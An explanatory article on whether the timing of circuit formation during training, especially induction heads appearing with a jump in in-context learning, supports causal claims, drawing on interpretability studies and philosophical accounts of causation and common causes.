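# Circuit formation and loss changes at the same point in training as evidence for mechanistic claims

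## What it means to say that a circuit causes a capability

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside a neural network and the parts that carry them out. A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. Researchers in the field have repeatedly argued that when a circuit appears at the same step of training as a drop in the network's error, the circuit explains the drop. They have argued this about induction heads, which form in language models as those models get better at using earlier text to predict what comes next, and about the Fourier circuit, which uses sines and cosines and forms in small networks when they learn modular addition.

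The strength of the argument depends on what it means to say that a circuit "explains" an improvement in capability. It could mean that the network now uses the circuit to perform the task, that the circuit caused the improvement when it happened, or that the improvement could not have happened without the circuit. An experiment can settle one of these claims and leave the other two open.

### Training steps, checkpoints and circuits

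A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. Training usually starts from random weights. At each step, an algorithm runs the network on a batch of examples, computes the loss, which measures how wrong the outputs are, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Its loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, in units called nats, and a probability of one in twenty gives about 3.0. The average loss falls gradually for most of training. A phase change is an abrupt change in a model's behaviour or internals during training.

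A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training. Researchers can use a series of checkpoints to examine the network as it was at step 1,000 or step 50,000. But Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), surveying the field in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, observe that interpretability research mostly treats a trained model as static. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) object to that habit in *Position*. They argue that why a model gives a certain output for a certain input is a different question from why it developed that behaviour, and that researchers can rarely answer the second from the finished weights alone.

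The networks behind present-day language models are mostly transformers. A transformer holds a vector (a list of numbers) for every token position in the text, and each layer adds something to it. Leaving out some rescaling, a layer turns the vectors h into

h′ = h + Attn(h), and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′).

The MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, works on each position separately. Attn is the sum of the outputs of several attention heads, which move information from earlier token positions to the current one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes this movement as the basic thing a head does. A head computes a query, q, from the vector at the current position, and a key, k_s, and a value, v_s, from the vector at each available position s. It then weights position s in proportion to exp(q·k_s/√d), where d is the length of the query and key vectors,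 averages the values with those weights, and adds a transformed version of the average to the vector at the current position. Queries and keys determine where the information comes from, and values determine what the head moves. Saying that a head "attends to" a token means only that the weight on that token's position is high.

Because every component adds its output to the same running total, researchers can remove one component's contribution, let the rest of the network run, and see what changes. The shared total also makes the network natural to draw as a graph, with components as nodes and the flow of information as edges. Barez and colleagues use "circuit" to mean a part of that graph whose nodes and edges jointly contribute to some computation.

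### The induction circuit

Suppose a text contains the words "Mrs Dursley", runs on for a few sentences, and then arrives at "Mrs" again. A reader would expect "Dursley" next. The induction circuit, which Elhage and colleagues first described in transformers of two layers without MLPs, produces the same expectation with two attention heads in different layers. (For simplicity, take each word to be one token.)

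The head in the earlier layer is a previous-token head. At every position, it attends to the token just before and copies information about that token to the current position. After it runs, the vector at "Dursley" contains information about both that word and the "Mrs" before it.

The head in the later layer is the induction head. At the second "Mrs", its query encodes the current token, "Mrs". Its keys come from what the previous-token head wrote, so the key at each position encodes the token one place back. The query therefore matches the key at "Dursley", which follows the first "Mrs". The induction head attends to "Dursley" and copies it, raising the probability that the model gives to "Dursley" as the next token. In an ordinary transformer this takes at least two layers, because the induction head can read only what an earlier layer has written.

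After the sequence A B … A, the circuit promotes B, whatever A and B are. It does not depend on stored knowledge that "Mrs" often precedes a surname. If "Mrs Dursley" appeared earlier but the text now continues with "Mrs Potter", the circuit still promotes "Dursley", which makes the prediction worse.

Because the induction rule works on arbitrary tokens, researchers can test for it on nonsense. They show the model a string of random tokens twice and measure how strongly each head attends, during the second pass, to the token that induction would copy. This measure is called the prefix-matching score. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define an induction head as one that, on such strings, attends to the right token and raises its probability. This definition does not depend on which circuit produces the behaviour. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI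 language model, they saw signs of a different circuit, in which an earlier head passes along the position of the previous "Mrs" and the induction head attends to the token one position later. Researchers can therefore tell from a high score how a head behaves, but they still have to infer the circuit behind it.

### In-context learning, measured in two ways, and grokking

In-context learning means that a model uses material in the prompt to predict better, without any change to its weights. People use the term for two different measures.

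One measure is the token-loss difference, which is the loss at the 50th token of a text minus the loss at the 500th, averaged over many texts. If a model's average loss is 3.0 nats at the 50th token and 2.7 at the 500th, the difference is 0.3, and higher is better. Olsson and colleagues, who introduced the measure, subtracted in the opposite order. They chose the two positions somewhat arbitrarily. By the 50th token a model has had the chance to pick up the language and the type of document, and the 500th is near the end of the 512-token stretches they used. Subtracting removes much of the effect of the model's general competence and leaves what it gains from the extra context. But the difference depends on both losses, so a model that only got worse at the 50th token would score higher.

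The other measure is few-shot accuracy. Each prompt gives a few worked examples of a task, such as words paired with their opposites, followed by a new word, and the score is the share of prompts the model completes correctly. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, use ten examples per prompt. They gave the token-loss difference its own name because earlier work had often treated it as interchangeable with few-shot accuracy. The two measures need not agree, because names, phrases and topics recur in ordinary prose, and a model can use them to predict the 500th token without being able to infer a task from examples. So anyone who claims that a circuit causes in-context learning needs to say which measure they mean.

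Grokking is a sudden rise in test accuracy long after a network has fitted its training data. In the standard example, a small network learns modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. It gets its training sums right early on but stays near chance on unseen sums for many more steps before it gets those right too.

### What counts as a cause

The philosopher James Woodward's account of causation fits experimental work of this kind. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* presents it, X causes Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y or the probabilities of Y's values. A randomised experiment is the standard example.

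The usual illustration is a barometer. Falling air pressure lowers the reading and also brings the storm, so readings predict storms very well. Forcing the needle down by hand does nothing to the weather. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, where "do" marks a value that someone has set and not merely observed,

P(storm | reading = low) ≠ P(storm), but P(storm | do(reading = low)) = P(storm).

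The worry about the opening argument is that something else in training might produce both the circuit and the capability, just as a drop in air pressure causes both a falling barometer reading and a storm.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* lists four conditions that an intervention on X must meet to reveal an effect of X on Y. The intervention alone must fix the value of X. It must not affect Y by a route that bypasses X, as happens in a drug trial when taking a pill makes patients feel better regardless of what is in it. It must not result from something that affects Y by another route. And it must leave the other causes of Y unchanged, apart from those on the path from X to Y.

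It is hard to change a circuit during training without also changing other things that affect the loss. Suppose researchers prevent an induction circuit from forming by deleting all repeated phrases from the training data, and the model then never learns to predict repeated phrases. The missing circuit may be the reason, but the model has also lost every example from which it could have learned to use repetition in some other way. The result therefore does not establish that the missing circuit caused the failure.

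X may still cause Y even if changing X alone leaves Y unchanged. In the encyclopedia's example from genetics, one group of genes produces a trait, but switching it off activates a dormant second group that produces the same trait. Intervening on the first group alone therefore changes nothing, even though that group was producing the trait. To detect its effect, a geneticist keeps the second group inactive while varying the first. Philosophers accordingly distinguish a total cause, where changing X alone changes Y, from a direct cause, where changing X changes Y while everything else is held fixed. Neural networks can also have backup mechanisms like the second group of genes.

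### Three claims about one circuit

With this account in hand, "the circuit explains the capability" divides according to what one would intervene on, and when.

The implementation claim is that a circuit carries out a capability in a given checkpoint. It implies that disabling the circuit in that checkpoint, with any backup components held fixed, would immediately damage the capability. The formation claim is that the circuit's formation caused a particular change in loss or capability during training. It implies that if the circuit had been prevented from forming during that period, the change would not have happened when it did. The prerequisite claim is that a later capability could not have developed if the circuit had not formed first.

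One of these claims can be true of a circuit while another is false. Suppose an induction circuit forms at step 2,000 of a training run, and the loss on repeated names falls at the same time. By step 100,000, other heads perform the same function. Disabling the induction head in the final checkpoint then does not raise the loss, even with the outputs of backup heads held fixed, so the implementation claim is false of that checkpoint. The formation claim is still true if the loss does not fall at step 2,000 when experimenters rerun the training from the same starting weights and block only the circuit. The prerequisite claim is false if the later heads still develop in that blocked run, for example by step 10,000. It is true if they cannot develop without an induction circuit to build on, even though the finished network no longer uses that circuit.

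The implementation claim can be true even if the formation claim is false. For example, the loss might fall at step 2,000 because cruder heads raise the probability of any word already in the text, and an induction circuit might replace those heads at step 5,000. Disabling the induction head in the final checkpoint would then ruin the prediction of repeated names, but the circuit could not have caused the fall at step 2,000 because it did not yet exist.

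Biderman and colleagues discuss selective neurons, which respond to one particular output class and once seemed a promising way to interpret a network. Later work found that these neurons harm performance and are left over from early training, so their presence in a trained model does not show that the model needs them. Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that induction heads help models learn function-vector heads, which are attention heads whose output carries a compact representation of the task shown in the prompt. This is close to claiming that induction heads are a prerequisite, but it is weaker, because a model without them may just take longer to learn function-vector heads.

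### Which evidence bears on which claim

Timing across checkpoints is the easiest evidence to collect. Researchers compute, for example, the prefix-matching score and the token-loss difference at every saved step and compare the two curves. The comparison bears most directly on the formation claim and can refute it, because a circuit cannot have caused an improvement that was complete before any part of the circuit existed. If the curves rise together, that is still only a correlation and doesn't establish that the circuit caused the improvement.

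Ablating a component of a finished model means removing or replacing its output to see what the network does without it. This intervention addresses the implementation claim. Barez and colleagues write that ablating an induction head in the final model shows that the behaviour depends on the head at that checkpoint, but does not support the stronger claim that the circuit's formation caused the capability to develop.

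To test that stronger claim, researchers have to intervene during training. A training-time intervention changes the data, loss, architecture or activations during training to alter whether or when a circuit forms. In one common design, researchers start two or more continuations from the same checkpoint, vary a single factor between them, and compare the resulting models. Training-time interventions test the formation claim most directly. They are also the only one of these methods that can test the prerequisite claim, provided the altered run continues long enough for the later capability to appear. A single run that acquires the capability without the circuit refutes the prerequisite claim, but a run that fails to acquire it does not prove the claim, because the capability might still have emerged without the circuit given more steps, other data or a larger network.

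## Induction heads and in-context learning appear together in training

The best-known argument from timing comes from Olsson and colleagues, who hypothesise that induction heads carry out most of the in-context learning in transformers of every size. Some of their six arguments rely on ablating heads or altering the architecture, but Argument 1 uses only training checkpoints. They found that in models with more than one layer, induction heads form during the same short stretch of training in which the token-loss difference jumps.

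### The models and the measurements

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers, with one training run for each. The small models have one to six layers. Half of them have only attention heads, and half also have MLPs. The full-scale models, which Anthropic also used in other projects, range from 4 layers and 13 million weights to 40 layers and 13 billion weights.

The researchers could follow the small models much more closely because they saved 200 checkpoints of each, one every 50 million tokens, over about 10 billion tokens of training. They saved the full-scale models only each time the number of training steps doubled, which gave 14 or 15 checkpoints per model. For the full-scale models of up to 16 layers, three successive checkpoints fall at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens.

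At every checkpoint, the researchers ran the model on the same 10,000 passages and recorded the loss on every token. To compute prefix-matching scores, they generated strings of 25 random tokens, leaving out the most and least common ones, and gave the model each string repeated four times in a row. They tested separately whether a head also raises the probability of the token it attends to.

The prefix-matching score does not identify the circuit behind the behaviour, so for the small models the researchers also used the weights to calculate how strongly each head attends to matches in the output of heads in earlier layers. They counted each earlier head according to how much it attended to the previous token in a sample text. The result agreed well with the prefix-matching score, so in those models a rising score is good evidence that the two-head circuit is forming.

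### One window, several changes

The token-loss difference stays below 0.15 nats early in training. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, it climbs to about 0.4 nats and stays there for the rest of training. At 0.4 nats, the model typically gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th, compared with less than 1.2 times at 0.15 nats.

Olsson and colleagues marked out this window by how fast the token-loss difference was changing, and then looked at what else happened inside it. The prefix-matching scores of some heads shot up in the same window. In the large models it covers perhaps 1 or 2 per cent of training. (The dates are approximate. In their technical notes on the small models, the researchers put the change at about 1 to 3 billion tokens.)

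"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" checks whether the choice of positions 50 and 500 produced the jump by looking at how the loss falls across a text. Before the jump, the loss largely stops falling around the 50th token. Afterwards it keeps falling, so the model has begun to benefit from distant context in general.

The final value of about 0.4 nats is nearly the same in a two-layer model and in one with 13 billion weights. Larger models predict better at every position, but they gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens of a text, and subtracting one loss from the other cancels that early gain.

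The average loss changes too. For most of training it falls more and more slowly, but in this window it briefly falls faster. This leaves a visible bump in the curve, the only one the researchers found. They point out that the average covers so many tokens that a new skill such as arithmetic would barely affect it. So a visible bump means that predictions changed on a large share of ordinary text.

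To see how predictions changed overall, the researchers took one token from each of the 10,000 texts and recorded the model's loss on every token at each checkpoint. Each checkpoint is then a point in a 10,000-dimensional space, and training traces a path through it. The researchers drew this path in two dimensions using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. The path turns sharply during the window, which means the model began to improve on a different mix of tokens than before.

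In an ordinary one-layer model, the token-loss difference never rises much, the loss curve has no bump and the training path does not turn. The model also never forms induction heads, as expected, because they need two layers. This fits the hypothesis, but one-layer models differ from deeper ones in many other ways.

### Which tokens get easier and which get harder

Olsson and colleagues also compared the model's loss on each token in the opening of *Harry Potter* between the start and end of the training window. Most of the changes were on repeated text. The name "Dursleys" is split into several tokens, and the model became much better at predicting the last of them, "leys", when the name had appeared before.

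After the window, the model became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter". The passage has "Mrs Dursley" twice before that, so the model expects "Dursley" again. An induction circuit would make "Potter" harder to predict, but general progress in English would not. The error is therefore stronger evidence of induction than the improvements, many of which other mechanisms could also produce. The researchers offer this single passage as an illustration, not as systematic evidence.

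### The case for a causal reading, and its limits

From all this, Olsson and colleagues build a case that the heads cause the improvement. The two changes coincide in a wide variety of models, which makes chance a poor explanation. Some connection almost certainly exists, and the simplest one is that induction heads drive the rise in in-context learning. Over 75 per cent of the final token-loss difference develops in the window, so one might "naively", as they put it, credit induction heads with that share. (If the final value is 0.4 nats, the difference must have been below 0.1 when the window opened.)

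Olsson and colleagues also looked for an outside trigger. They report that the window does not match any scheduled change in the training settings. This is clearest for weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero and which they lowered only at about 5 billion tokens. It is less clear for the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, because they raised it gradually over the first 1.5 billion tokens. That overlaps with the window of 1 to 3 billion tokens that they give for the small models. They also trained a set of small models on books alone and saw the same pattern. They note that every model saw the same tokens in the same order, except in the experiments that varied the dataset.

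The researchers rate this evidence, their Argument 1, as medium in strength and correlational. They give it the same rating whether the claim is that induction heads contribute some of the in-context learning or most of it, and the rating is the same for small attention-only models, small models with MLPs and large models.

They give three reasons for caution:

- In the large models they have only about 15 points in time, and two changes can easily seem to coincide at that resolution.
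- Both changes may have a shared cause. The model might, for instance, learn at this point how to make heads in different layers work together, which would allow induction heads to form along with other mechanisms that also help in-context learning.
- The token-loss difference may stay at 0.4 nats while the mechanisms behind it change. The loss at the 50th token keeps falling, and it is probably harder to improve by a fixed amount on a better starting point.

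Induction heads form with 98 per cent of training still to come, which limits how far Argument 1 supports the hypothesis. The idea that they do most of the in-context learning in a trained model is an implementation claim, but evidence about when they formed bears mainly on the formation claim. Using that evidence to support the implementation claim means assuming that the mechanism stayed much the same for the rest of training. Olsson and colleagues accept that their argument is stronger for the moment of the transition than for the end of training.

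### Five stages in a small language model

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked a similar small model in finer detail. The model has two layers of attention heads, no MLPs and about 3 million weights. They trained it for 50,000 steps on about 5 billion tokens and saved a checkpoint every 10 steps. For most of the analysis they used every tenth checkpoint, or about one per 10 million tokens, which is five times as often as Olsson and colleagues measured their small models.

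Hoogland and colleagues also divided up training in a new way. Olsson and colleagues had found their window by tracking in-context learning. Hoogland and colleagues looked for boundaries using a general measure of the network that requires no knowledge of heads or tasks, and only then examined what the model had learned between boundaries.

The measure is the local learning coefficient, which comes from a branch of statistics called singular learning theory. Take a setting of the weights at which the loss is at a local minimum, so that no small change lowers it. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is higher by at most ε. As ε shrinks towards zero, so does this volume, approximately as

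V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

where c is a constant and m is a whole number that matters less. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient.

Suppose a network has only two weights, a and b, and moving them away from the minimum raises the loss by a² + b². The settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum fill a disc of area πε, so λ is 1. If the loss rises by a² alone, b can take any value without changing the loss, so these settings fill a strip whose width is proportional to the square root of ε, and λ is ½. Each weight that raises the loss by its square adds ½, and an unused weight adds nothing. A weight that enters as a fourth power has little effect near the minimum and adds ¼. Barez and colleagues therefore describe the coefficient as a measure of effective local complexity.

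No one can compute these volumes for a real network, so Hoogland and colleagues estimate the coefficient. They take a checkpoint, move its weights at random while pulling them back towards their starting values, and measure the average rise in loss. A larger rise gives a higher estimate. They then plot the estimates over training, smooth the curve, and place a boundary wherever it levels off. This gave five stages, LM1 to LM5.

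| Stage | Training steps | Tokens seen by the end | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | 0.09 billion | The model learns which token tends to follow which |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | 0.7 billion | It learns common sequences of three and four tokens, and begins to use position |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | 0.9 billion | Previous-token heads form |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | 1.7 billion | Induction heads form, and the token-loss difference rises |
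| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | 5 billion | The researchers found no significant change |

The pattern that Olsson and colleagues reported appears again in LM4, when two heads in the second layer gain high prefix-matching scores as in-context learning improves. The finer sampling also shows that the circuit forms in stages. In LM2, the weights of the future previous-token heads and induction heads start to line up, so that the induction heads can use the output of the previous-token heads. The previous-token heads begin to develop in LM3. Hoogland and colleagues conclude that the circuit begins to form before any measurable change in the model's outputs or attention patterns.

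When the circuit forms therefore depends on which part of it is measured. The circuit and the capability appear together if the circuit is measured by its prefix-matching score, but the weights show it starting to form well before the capability appears. This order would be expected if the circuit caused the capability, but an early change that did not cause it would show the same order.

The researchers trained the model five times in all, varying the starting weights and the order of the data. The coefficient marked out stages LM1 to LM4 in every run. In three runs it also split LM5 into smaller stages, but the estimates are noisy that late in training.

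### How far to trust the coefficient

The theory defines the local learning coefficient only at a local minimum of the loss, and a network in mid-training is usually not at one. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge this and report that the estimates are still stable if the pull back to the starting point is strong enough. In *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks*, a post about the study, the team call using the coefficient away from a minimum "a slight sleight of hand". They suggest that the model may be at a minimum for some part of its data, but they have no theory that shows this.

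The boundaries also depend on the researchers' choices. Changing the spacing between checkpoints, the amount of smoothing or the rule for what counts as level could move or remove a boundary.

A more serious problem with using the coefficient to track circuits is that it also responds to many other things. It falls during LM3, while previous-token heads are forming, and Hoogland and colleagues cannot say why. It also marks LM5 as a separate stage, though they found no corresponding change. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) uses the same five stages and also leaves the main developments of LM5 undetermined. Hoogland and colleagues also trained a second kind of transformer on a simple statistical task. Its coefficient fell for long periods as many of its weights shrank to zero, and they suspect that this shrinkage explains part of the fall.

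Hoogland and colleagues also trained a one-layer language model, which cannot form the two-layer induction circuit. Its coefficient still dropped early in training, and a bump in the loss followed. Neither a change in the coefficient nor a bump in the loss is therefore enough to identify the induction circuit. In the two-layer model, they identified the circuit from the scores of individual heads. They do not claim to have shown that changes in the coefficient cause changes in the network's structure, and leave that to future work.

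### Larger models and longer training

Both studies are most informative about small models early in training. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) followed circuits across 300 billion training tokens in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. The models were from the Pythia family, whose developers published 154 checkpoints for each size, from the random starting weights to the end of training. The main Pythia suite has one training run per size on each dataset.

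Tigges and colleagues tested specific abilities, such as completing a sentence with the right one of two names, and looked for the heads that support them. The abilities and their supporting heads emerged at similar token counts in Pythia models of different sizes. Individual heads sometimes lost their role later in training and others took it over, but the overall algorithm stayed the same. These results extend the coincidence in timing beyond the token-loss difference to specific abilities. However, the models are not independent trials, because they all saw their data in the same order.

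Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, compared Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, three models of about the same size from different families. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion weights on any one token. Xu examined eight to ten checkpoints from a single training run of each model. Xu counted a head as an induction head if, on random tokens, its attention to the position that induction requires was at least 50 times what it would be if the head spread its attention evenly.

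In Pythia, at least three heads meet this standard by about 6 billion tokens. The strongest of them was still far below it at 1.1 billion, so the circuit formed between those two points, a range that contains the window of 2.5 to 5 billion. OLMo has three such heads by 23 billion tokens. OLMoE has them by 20 billion, but its developers published no earlier checkpoint, so the heads may have formed long before.

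Xu mainly asked whether induction heads form at the same time as attention sinks, heads that put much of their attention on the first token whatever the text contains. In OLMo the two clearly form separately, though researchers sometimes discuss them as parts of one transition in training. Sinks rose from 7 per cent of OLMo's heads at 117 billion tokens to 70 per cent at the next checkpoint, at 264 billion. This rise came more than ten times as far into training as the induction heads.

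In OLMoE, half of the heads were sinks by 419 billion tokens, about 20 times the token count at which Xu first saw induction heads. That gap depends on the threshold, though, because a tenth of the heads were already sinks at 41 billion tokens. In Pythia, induction heads and the first substantial group of sinks appear at the same checkpoint, and the checkpoints are too far apart to tell which came first.

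The OLMo result rules out the mass formation of sinks as a cause of anything that happened when the model's induction heads formed. It also shows when those heads formed and what happened to them afterwards. It does not repeat Argument 1 in a larger model, because Xu measured neither the loss curve nor the token-loss difference.

Xu compared the induction heads at the first checkpoint that had any with those at the end of training. Of all the heads in the two sets, only about a third were in both. In OLMo, the set changed because new heads joined, but in the other two models some of the strongest early heads stopped doing induction. The two strongest in OLMoE had attended to the right position about 160 times as strongly as uniform attention would, but one ended at three times that baseline and the other at the baseline. An induction head in a finished model may therefore not be one of those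 that formed in the window, even if the model performs induction throughout.

Xu then removed the outputs of heads that had dropped out and measured how well the models still completed repeated random sequences. In Pythia, removing them at the checkpoint where they formed had lowered accuracy by 10 percentage points. Removing them at the end of training did not lower it, and by then the heads had turned into attention sinks. In OLMoE, the two strongest early heads had switched to another part of the same task, finding the earlier occurrence of the current token. Removing one of them at the end of training still lowered accuracy by 3 points. Accuracy on this test was only 4 or 5 per cent by then, so Xu compared the drop with those from removing random sets of heads in the same layer, and it was well outside their range.

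## What a coincidence in time can and cannot show

Olsson and colleagues treated the occurrence of two changes in the same stretch of training as evidence that they were causally linked. People made inferences of this kind long before neural networks existed, and philosophers have worked out in some detail what such inferences can establish.

### From varying together to a common cause

John Stuart Mill's nineteenth-century method of concomitant variations holds that if one thing varies whenever another does, either one causes the other or some further causal fact connects them. Mill thought that anatomists could see which organs went with which functions, but not whether the organs made the functions possible or both were effects of something else. To find out, they would have had to construct an animal and see whether it lived. Anyone who trains neural networks can run something close to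 that experiment, though with drawbacks.

The philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach gave the idea a mathematical form in a book that appeared in 1956. Suppose that two events, A and B, occur together more often than chance would allow,

P(A and B) > P(A) × P(B),

and that neither causes the other. Reichenbach's principle is that some earlier event C then causes both. Once we know whether C happened, learning that A happened no longer makes B any more likely:

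P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C),

and the same holds when C does not happen. In Reichenbach's terms, C "screens off" A from B.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) discusses Reichenbach's example of a theatre troupe whose leading man and leading lady usually eat together. Suppose their food is tainted one time in ten, and each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 after tainted food and 0.1 otherwise. Each is then ill on 17 per cent of nights. If the illnesses were unconnected, both actors would be ill on 2.9 per cent of nights, but the shared meals raise this to 7.3 per cent. Yet on a night when both are ill, there is an 88 per cent chance that they ate tainted food and a 12 per cent chance that they fell ill separately. So even if a common cause explains why two events generally coincide, it may not explain why they coincide in a single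 training run.

### Steady trends and sudden jumps

In *Venetian Sea Levels, British Bread Prices, and the Principle of the Common Cause* (2001), Elliott Sober makes a well-known objection to the principle using two rising trends. He imagines eight years in which the sea level in Venice and the price of bread in Britain both rise every year, the sea level from 22 to 31 and the price from 4 to 20. Both are below their averages in the first four years and above them in the last four, so the probability that both are above average in a given year is one half, rather than the one quarter expected if they were independent. Their correlation coefficient is 0.99. Yet they rise for separate reasons, and a common cause isn't plausible.

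*Venetian Sea Levels, British Bread Prices*, San Pedro's reassessment of Sober's argument, discusses two replies. Kevin Hoover holds that Sober has found an association in a sample, not a correlation between probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia explains the difference with balls drawn from an urn. The share of black balls drawn is a good estimate of the share in the urn only if each draw is independent of the last. This year's sea level is close to last year's, so eight years of data are not eight independent draws. Daniel Steel accepts that the correlation is genuine but traces it to mixing. Two quantities may be unrelated within each of two periods, but if both are higher in the later period, pooling the periods makes them correlated. Steel concludes that the principle does not apply to data of this kind, and that Sober's counterexample therefore stands.

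San Pedro points out that the correlation disappears once we know whether a year falls in the later half of the period, although it is hard to see how a date could be a cause. San Pedro's own answer is that two rising series are bound to correlate, so their correlation is not an improbable coincidence and needs no causal explanation.

The matter is not settled. The Stanford Encyclopedia warns that excluding time series from the principle of the common cause might rule out too much. An actor who is ill today is more likely to be ill tomorrow, so the theatre troupe's illnesses also form a time series. Reiss (2007), in *Time series, nonsense correlations and the principle of the common cause*, finds problems both with attempts to explain the counterexample away and with attempts to show that it makes no practical difference, and proposes a revised principle.

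Over a whole training run, the loss falls, most abilities improve and many internal measures rise. A high correlation between a circuit's score and a capability's score across all the checkpoints is therefore about as informative as the correlation between British bread prices and Venetian sea levels, which both rose over time.

A jump is different because it happens at a particular time. Two unrelated jumps could happen at quite different times, so it is surprising if they coincide. Hofer-Szabó, in *The Reichenbachian Common Cause*, quotes Reichenbach's example of two lamps that suddenly go out. It is improbable that both bulbs burned out at the same moment, so we look for a blown fuse. The coincidence is good evidence that the two failures are connected, even though neither caused the other.

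Comparing year-to-year changes in Sober's data, instead of levels, separates jumps from the trend and lowers the correlation from 0.99 to 0.47. The remaining correlation comes entirely from one year, when the sea level rose by 3 instead of its usual 1 and bread prices rose by 4. But a coincidence between jumps is less surprising when jumps are common, and bread prices rose by 4 in three of the seven intervals, so an unrelated jump in sea level had a 3 in 7 chance of coinciding with one of those rises.

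### A worked example

Sober advises judging such evidence by likelihoods, meaning how probable each hypothesis makes the observation. In a hypothetical example, a researcher divides training into 15 equal intervals. A circuit's score jumps in one of them, and so does a capability.

If the two jumps are unrelated and each is equally likely to fall in any of the 15 intervals between checkpoints, they coincide 1 time in 15. But networks tend to change fastest early in training. If both jumps had to fall in the first 5 intervals, they would coincide 1 time in 5. Calculating the odds from the total number of intervals can therefore make a coincidence look like stronger evidence than it is.

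Suppose three hypotheses are equally probable at the start: the circuit drives the capability, a shared cause produces both, or the two are unrelated. Suppose also that under each of the first two, the jumps land in the same interval 95 per cent of the time, which leaves some room for an effect that lags into the next interval. Each hypothesis's probability after a coincidence is its starting probability times its likelihood, divided by the sum of these products for all three.

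| Hypothesis | Probability before | Probability of a coincidence | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The circuit drives the capability | 1/3 | 0.95 | 0.48 |
| A shared cause produces both | 1/3 | 0.95 | 0.48 |
| The two are unrelated | 1/3 | 0.07 | 0.04 |

The coincidence nearly rules out chance, but it doesn't help decide between the circuit and a shared cause, which remain equally probable. A researcher who began by thinking a shared cause twice as likely as the circuit would still think so afterwards. With the likelihood of 1 in 5, the final probabilities are about 0.45 for the circuit, 0.45 for a shared cause and 0.10 for chance, which is slightly more probable than in the first calculation.

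To decide between those two hypotheses, a researcher needs an observation that is more probable under one than the other. The order of events is such an observation only when the capability rises before the circuit forms, because the opposite order fits both hypotheses.

### Why many models are not many trials

Repeated runs seem to make chance an even less credible explanation. If three independent runs each had a 1 in 15 probability of showing the coincidence by chance, all three would show it only 1 time in 3,375. For the 34 models that Olsson and colleagues studied, the probability would be negligible.

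But those models mostly saw the same tokens in the same order. If one stretch of the training data set off a circuit, and something unrelated in the same stretch set off a capability, every model trained on that data would show both changes at the same point. The probability of the coincidence would still be 1 in 15, however many models there were, because it happened once, in the data. Real models also differ in their starting weights and sizes, so the true figure for 34 models lies somewhere between 1 in 15 and the figure for 34 independent trials. Shared architectures, tokenisers and training settings bring it closer to 1 in 15.

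Tigges and colleagues found that heads appear at similar token counts across model sizes, so we can largely predict when a head will form in the next size from when it formed in the last. If the circuit and the capability both appear in the next model at the expected token counts, that model therefore adds little evidence that the match in timing is more than chance.

A match in timing between a circuit and a capability is stronger evidence when it holds across runs in which the circuit forms at different times, because two unrelated triggers would have to coincide in every run. Comparing runs also guards against a quirk of one set of starting weights. The usual check is to vary the starting weights and the data order separately. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) used nine such variants of a 160-million-weight Pythia model from the PolyPythias collection. Three changed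 the random seed, three the data order and three the starting weights. The effect studied, a temporary fall in accuracy below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, appeared in all nine, though the lowest accuracy ranged from 15 to 36 per cent. This makes an accident of one run very unlikely, but it does not rule out a cause shared by the circuit and the effect, which would also act in every run.

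### Other sources of a coincidence, and how to check for them

Olsson and colleagues suggested that the model might learn at this point to combine heads in different layers, which could be a shared cause of induction heads and the change in loss. A later head can use an earlier head's output only once its query, key or value weights align with what the earlier head writes. If many pairs of heads become aligned during the same period, induction heads would be one result, and other pairs could improve the model's use of distant text. Measuring this alignment for every pair of heads would show whether other pairs become aligned in the same window. A more direct test is to block only the induction heads while the other pairs develop.

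The other candidate is repetition in the data. In a novel that keeps mentioning the Dursleys, an induction circuit reduces the loss, but so do simpler heads that raise the probability of any word already in the text. Both could begin to form once the model has learned the most common word sequences and repeated names account for more of its remaining error. To separate their effects, a researcher could train on texts in which names recur but the word before a name is different each time. The induction rule would then find no match at those names, while the simpler heads would still be useful. If the token-loss difference still jumped without induction heads forming, something else must have raised it.

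When checkpoints are far apart, two changes that happen between the same pair of checkpoints look simultaneous, even if one came well before the other. The published checkpoints of the Pythia models are 1,000 steps apart for most of training, or about 2.1 billion tokens, nearly as long as the whole window in which Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form. Saving more checkpoints around the change solves this problem. Dahiya and Blondin used a separately trained model with a checkpoint every 50 steps, and could date the first reliable effect of one set of heads to step 1,800 and of another to step 6,000. They caution that these dates depend on the checkpoints and are not the exact moments at which the heads formed.

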